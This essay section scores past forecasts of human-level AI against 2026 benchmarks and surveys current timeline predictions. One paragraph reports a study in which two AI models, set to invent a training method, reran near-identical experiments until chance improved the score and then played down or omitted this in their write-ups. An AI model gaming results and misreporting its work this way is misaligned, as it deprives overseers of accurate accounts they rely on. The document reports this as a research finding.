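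METR's tasks suit AI because a computer can usually check the answer. The November update included some that need judgment, and the models did worse on them. When models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, the staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline at this work, and a year earlier models had fallen clearly short.

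The gap is wider on work that companies need done. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its staff's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that METR-style estimates at 80% reliability were 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI measured for the same models on its own work. For Google the ratio was 41. Some of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses, but a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the current rate.

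The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animation and product design. An agent's score is the share of projects on which human reviewers judge its work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra.

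AI is strongest in mathematics, where it has helped solve long-standing open problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check.

Inventing better AI is still much harder for AI systems. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to devise a new training method, and compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method did not help. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups played down or omitted this. Newer models also fell short of the human method, though they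 had probably seen it in training.

Physical work is the hardest to assess. Since 2025, Google DeepMind has had a version of Gemini that controls robots, and Anthropic reports substantial progress on robotics evaluations. But METR's tasks and the Remote Labor Index cover only computer work, so they don't measure how much physical work robots could do as well as people.

### Which definitions of human-level AI this meets

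AI has met the least demanding definitions of human-level AI. Legg's "impressive proto-AGI" arrived two to six years later than he predicted. In September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026)).

Kurzweil's standard was the Turing test, and whether AI has passed it depends on the version. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute conversations in which each judge talked to a person and a machine at once. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. Kurzweil's own bet has stricter rules, which require each of three judges to conduct two-hour interviews.

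Brockman's definition was AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is below half, and the index covers only work that a freelancer can do remotely. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that AI also fell short on the work of Epoch AI's staff. An AI with even one lasting weakness fails Legg's test for "minimal AGI", and he still sees several. Muehlhauser's threshold, 95% of human occupations, includes jobs that require manual work. Cotra's definition requires the economy to grow ten times faster, and it has not begun to do so.

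This section therefore scores the forecasts on the basis that human-level AI has not yet arrived. Someone who counts AI that can do expert mathematics and week-long software tasks as human-level would score Legg's 2009 forecast as nearly perfect.

### The forecasts side by side

The table gives each forecast's date and any probability the forecaster assigned to human-level AI arriving by December 2026. Most forecasters named a year without saying how sure they were.

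| Forecast | Date or odds | Chance by December 2026 | Hardware inputs | Software assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2009 | Most likely 2025, mean 2028 | 47–50% | Close for supercomputers, six times too fast for desktops | Right kind of model, wrong methods |
| Legg, 2011 interview | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | about 45% | As above | As above |
| Moravec, 2009 | Hardware by 2029–2039 | Not stated | Prices fell slightly faster than he allowed | Software would follow hardware: open |
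| Markram, 2009 | Detailed simulated brain by 2019 | Treated as certain | Affordable at $1 billion by about 2018 | Failed: no brain data to load |
| Modha's group, 2009 | Cortex-scale simulation by 2019 | Not stated | Reached the scale in 2012, far slower than real time | None made |
| Kurzweil, 2005 to 2012 | Hardware by about 2020, Turing test by 2029 | Not stated | 15 to 19 years too early | Came from training, not brain scans |
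| Eliasmith, 2015 | Brain-sized systems by about 2040 | Not stated | Ahead of schedule, by using more chips | Untested at that scale |
| Sutton, 2015 | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040, 10% never | about 15% | Nearly right for AI chips | No rate given |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Hardware only: 30% already, 45% more by 2040 | 48%, for hardware | On schedule or slightly ahead | None made |
| Brockman, 2018 | AGI by 2023 not ruled out | Not stated | Growth about 1,000 times too high | Left out |
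| Carey, 2018 | AGI more than six years away | Not stated | Growth too fast, price assumptions sound | Fixed learning efficiency: wrong |

No forecaster on the list got every input right. Legg and Sutton, the two who gave odds for human-level AI, did not calculate those odds from the price of computing, so their forecasts suffered little when prices fell more slowly than they expected.

### Scoring a probability

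A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, and each person in the table made only one or two about human-level AI. Pooling them does not help much, because they concern the same event and will mostly be right or wrong together. Kurzweil graded 147 of his predictions, but he had attached no probabilities to them, so his success rate does not show whether he was overconfident.

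Even a single probability can be given a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

When forecasts are scored by the squared gap between forecast and outcome, with lower scores being better, people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone believes an event has a 30% chance. If they say 30%, they expect to score 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If they say 0%, they expect 0.30, and if they say 50%, 0.25. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Scoring by the unsquared gap is not proper, because the same person would expect 0.42 for saying 30% and 0.30 for saying 0%.

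The next table scores the forecasts that included probabilities, first as of December 2026 and then assuming human-level AI arrives by the end of 2028. Grace ran the survey in the table in 2016. For dates between those stated in the survey or by Sutton, the probabilities come from log-normal curves like the one fitted to Legg's forecast.

| Forecast | Chance by December 2026 | Score if it has not arrived | Chance by end of 2028 | Score if it arrives by then |
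|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2009 | 50% | 0.25 | 63% | 0.14 |
| Legg, 2011 interview | 45% | 0.20 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Sutton, 2015 | 15% | 0.02 | 20% | 0.64 |
| Survey of researchers, 2016 | 12% | 0.01 | 15% | 0.72 |
| Cotra, 2020 | under 8% | under 0.01 | under 8% | over 0.85 |

As of December 2026, Cotra's forecast scores best and Legg's scores worst, no better than a coin toss. That order could reverse completely by the end of 2028, so any ranking made now mostly reflects what the person making it expects to happen in 2027 and 2028.

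### Replacing one input at a time

Kurzweil's hardware date is the easiest to analyze because he stated a target of 10^16 calculations per second, a budget of $1,000 and a starting point of 10^12 in 2009. Each row below changes one of these inputs and keeps the rest.

| Input changed | Kurzweil's value | Actual value | New date | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computing | Halves every 10 months | Halves every 1.7 to 2.5 years | 2035–2039 | 15 to 19 years later |
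| What the money must buy | A machine that runs the program | A three-month training run with 18 years of brain computation | 2025 | 5 years later |
| Budget | $1,000 | About $200 million | 2005 | 15 years earlier |
| Algorithms | No gain | Three times better each year | 2014 | 6 years earlier |

The $200 million is roughly what the chips for GPT-4's training run would have cost at early-2023 prices, if the run took three months at a third of peak speed. The training row uses Carey's childhood milestone.

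Changing the first three inputs together gives 2023, the year of GPT-4, whose training run was the first known to use 18 years of computation at Kurzweil's rate. That is only three years after his date because the larger budget nearly offset the other two changes.

The algorithm row also assumes that the methods of 2009 already learned as efficiently as a brain, which they did not. Adding Cotra's 300-fold penalty for the algorithms of 2020, and threefold progress a year since, moves the date from early 2023 to the end of that year. The shift is small because the penalty and the progress, which would each move the forecast by several years, almost cancel.

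Nobody thinks human-level AI arrived in 2023, so something else must be wrong. The brain estimate could be too low. Raising it a hundredfold, to 10^18, moves the date to late 2025, because effective compute has been growing about fifteenfold a year. The same change would add five and a half years at Kurzweil's rate, and eleven years if the only growth came from price-performance doubling every 1.7 years. The error could instead be in the assumption that a machine with a childhood's worth of computation learns what a child does, and the calculation can't distinguish between these explanations.

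Grace's wage comparison had similar luck, since its two errors about hardware prices also nearly cancelled.

### Surveys of researchers

In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues did not ask them to estimate the brain's computing power. In aggregate, the 352 who replied gave a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by about 2061.

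The researchers' answers depended heavily on the wording. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date moved to more than 120 years away. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so at least one of those answers must have been badly off.

Respondents also expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, which language models were doing by 2022. They thought it would take more than 40 years for AI to routinely prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. Ten years after the survey, AI was helping to solve long-standing open problems.

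When the group repeated the survey in 2022, the 50% date for machines doing every task was about 2060, almost unchanged. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, 2,778 researchers gave a date of 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 date.

Legg's and Sutton's middle dates, 2026 to 2028 and 2040, were decades earlier than the 2016 survey's. If human-level AI arrives in the next few years, people who forecast from computing trends will have been much more accurate than people who relied on inside knowledge of the field. The comparison is imperfect because some researchers may have taken their dates from Moravec or Kurzweil, as Muehlhauser warned, and because the survey's definition is stricter than Legg's.

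### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, thinks compute-based forecasting is a mistake. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) argues that the arrival date of AGI depends on how fast computing grows, how fast researchers' understanding improves, and how much computing they need at a given level of understanding. In his view, only the growth of computing follows a curve that anyone can extend, and the brain can't supply the missing numbers because engineers won't build intelligence the way evolution did. He compared this to the brain's power use, which is about 20 watts, since nobody would date AGI to the year when a computer could draw 20 watts.

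Carl Shulman replied that progress has come from computing, researchers' effort and time, and that computing has grown by many orders of magnitude while the research workforce has grown by only a few. The input that changes most deserves the most attention in a forecast. More computing also helps researchers find better algorithms, so some progress that seems to come from better understanding is a result of hardware.

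The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy objected that a constant number of researchers still produces a growing stock of ideas. She doubted that any affordable amount of computing would let an old chess-style search method match AlphaGo. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, answered with an experiment on chess programs. A modern program could win the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used, while modern hardware would make the winner's computation more than 1,000 times cheaper. Hardware had therefore contributed far more by that measure. But Christiano conceded that software mattered far more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because no realistic amount of hardware would bring the old program up to it.

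The experiment supports Shulman's view less than it seems to. Old methods eventually stop improving however much hardware they get, so a forecaster has to assume that someone will find the next method in time. Language-model researchers did find new methods in time. Their efficiency gains have also been steady enough to measure, at around threefold a year, which Yudkowsky's argument gave no reason to expect. His remaining factor, the amount of computing that human-level AI needs with today's methods, is still unknown, and Cotra's estimates of it spanned 13 orders of magnitude.

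### Whether Moravec was right

Yudkowsky's example of the method failing was Moravec, who he said had predicted human-level AI by 2010. Several readers thought this was a misreading. Christiano traced the date to the hardware forecast in *Mind Children*, which gave 2010 for a $10 million supercomputer and 2030 for a home computer. The essayist Gwern Branwen added that Moravec treated hardware as a prerequisite and thought the research could only really begin once hardware was cheap. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo checked the book and found that it predicted human-equivalent power on a personal computer in 40 years, by 2028, and machines that surpass people in every important way within 50.

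Moravec did well on hardware. At Roadrunner's price in 2008, his 10^13 operations per second cost about $1 million, a tenth of his budget. By 2017 a graphics card with that peak speed cost about $400, thirteen years before he expected a home computer to reach it. The price of 10^14 operations per second, his larger estimate from 1998, is also falling to his $1,000 threshold in the 2020s, as he predicted.

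Yudkowsky answered that by 1998 Moravec had watched ten more years go by and may have been revising an argument that was already failing. Kosoy made the stronger point that, if Moravec's threshold was right, the world crossed it around 2008 and no human-level AI followed. Moravec's defenders have to say that the software took many years to catch up, which would make the hardware date only the earliest date that human-level AI could arrive.

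Jacob Cannell, who has long argued that the brain is close to the physical limits of efficient computing, agreed that Yudkowsky had caricatured Moravec, but shared Yudkowsky's doubts about Cotra. Cannell thought that hardware had already matched the brain or soon would, so most of the uncertainty was about algorithms. This described the next five years well, except that developers also needed vast amounts of hardware to find out which algorithms worked.

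### The forecasts people remember

People quote Legg's forecast today partly because he co-founded DeepMind and partly because his date now looks plausible. They rarely mention forecasters who chose 2005 or 2090. If 95 people had picked years at random from this century, four or five would have landed in any given five-year period, and their success would not be evidence of forecasting skill.

The number 95 comes from *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which drew on 257 published statements about AI since the 1950s. Colleagues had collected these through a systematic literature search, so they include forgotten predictions as well as famous ones. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 statements that gave a date to a single middle year. The experts' dates varied widely and looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed.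 The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no evidence for it.

Most of the forecasts from 2005 to 2015 fit this habit. Legg was looking 16 to 19 years ahead in 2009, Kurzweil about 24 in 2005, and Sutton and Eliasmith about 25 in 2015. Anyone following the habit in those years would have predicted a date between 2020 and 2040, so choosing one near the late 2020s took no special insight.

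But someone who was only following the habit would have moved the date as the years passed. Legg says he had been predicting 2025 since about 1999, when it was 26 years away, and he kept close to that date for the next two decades. Kurzweil has also kept to 2029. A forecaster who keeps the same date while others postpone theirs is more likely to have a real argument for it, though Kurzweil's case shows that the argument can be mostly wrong.

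### The dates people give now

The earliest dates come from people who think AI is already speeding up its own development. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI accelerates research at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI abilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this well because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

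Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, said they expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could not have both. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Tom Davidson, whose model extended Cotra's, also moved to much earlier dates. But Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, still thinks that a shortage of computing for experiments could slow AI's self-improvement, particularly if better algorithms depend on ever larger training runs. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. Legg, who long gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, put the chance above 50% in November, provisionally at 65%.

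These forecasts change quickly. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, their most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which pushed its final phase back to between late 2027 and mid-2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By July, measurable progress was running at about 75% of the scenario's pace.

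The same group was also clearly overconfident in one forecast. In August, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The group now thinks METR's estimate implies a speedup of that size. If that estimate is right, the forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible, on a question only three months ahead.

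Later dates are harder to establish because sceptics seldom name a year. The best-documented one is 2047, from the 2023 survey, but that survey is three years old, and it replaced the previous survey's date after only a year. Naam argues that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real workplaces and how fast it is improving, and wants forecasters to start from companies' internal data instead. Sutton still expects human-level AI to need a different kind of system. Owen and Bye watched two of the year's best models fail to invent a training method and concluded that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", though they noted that it would have done far worse a year earlier.
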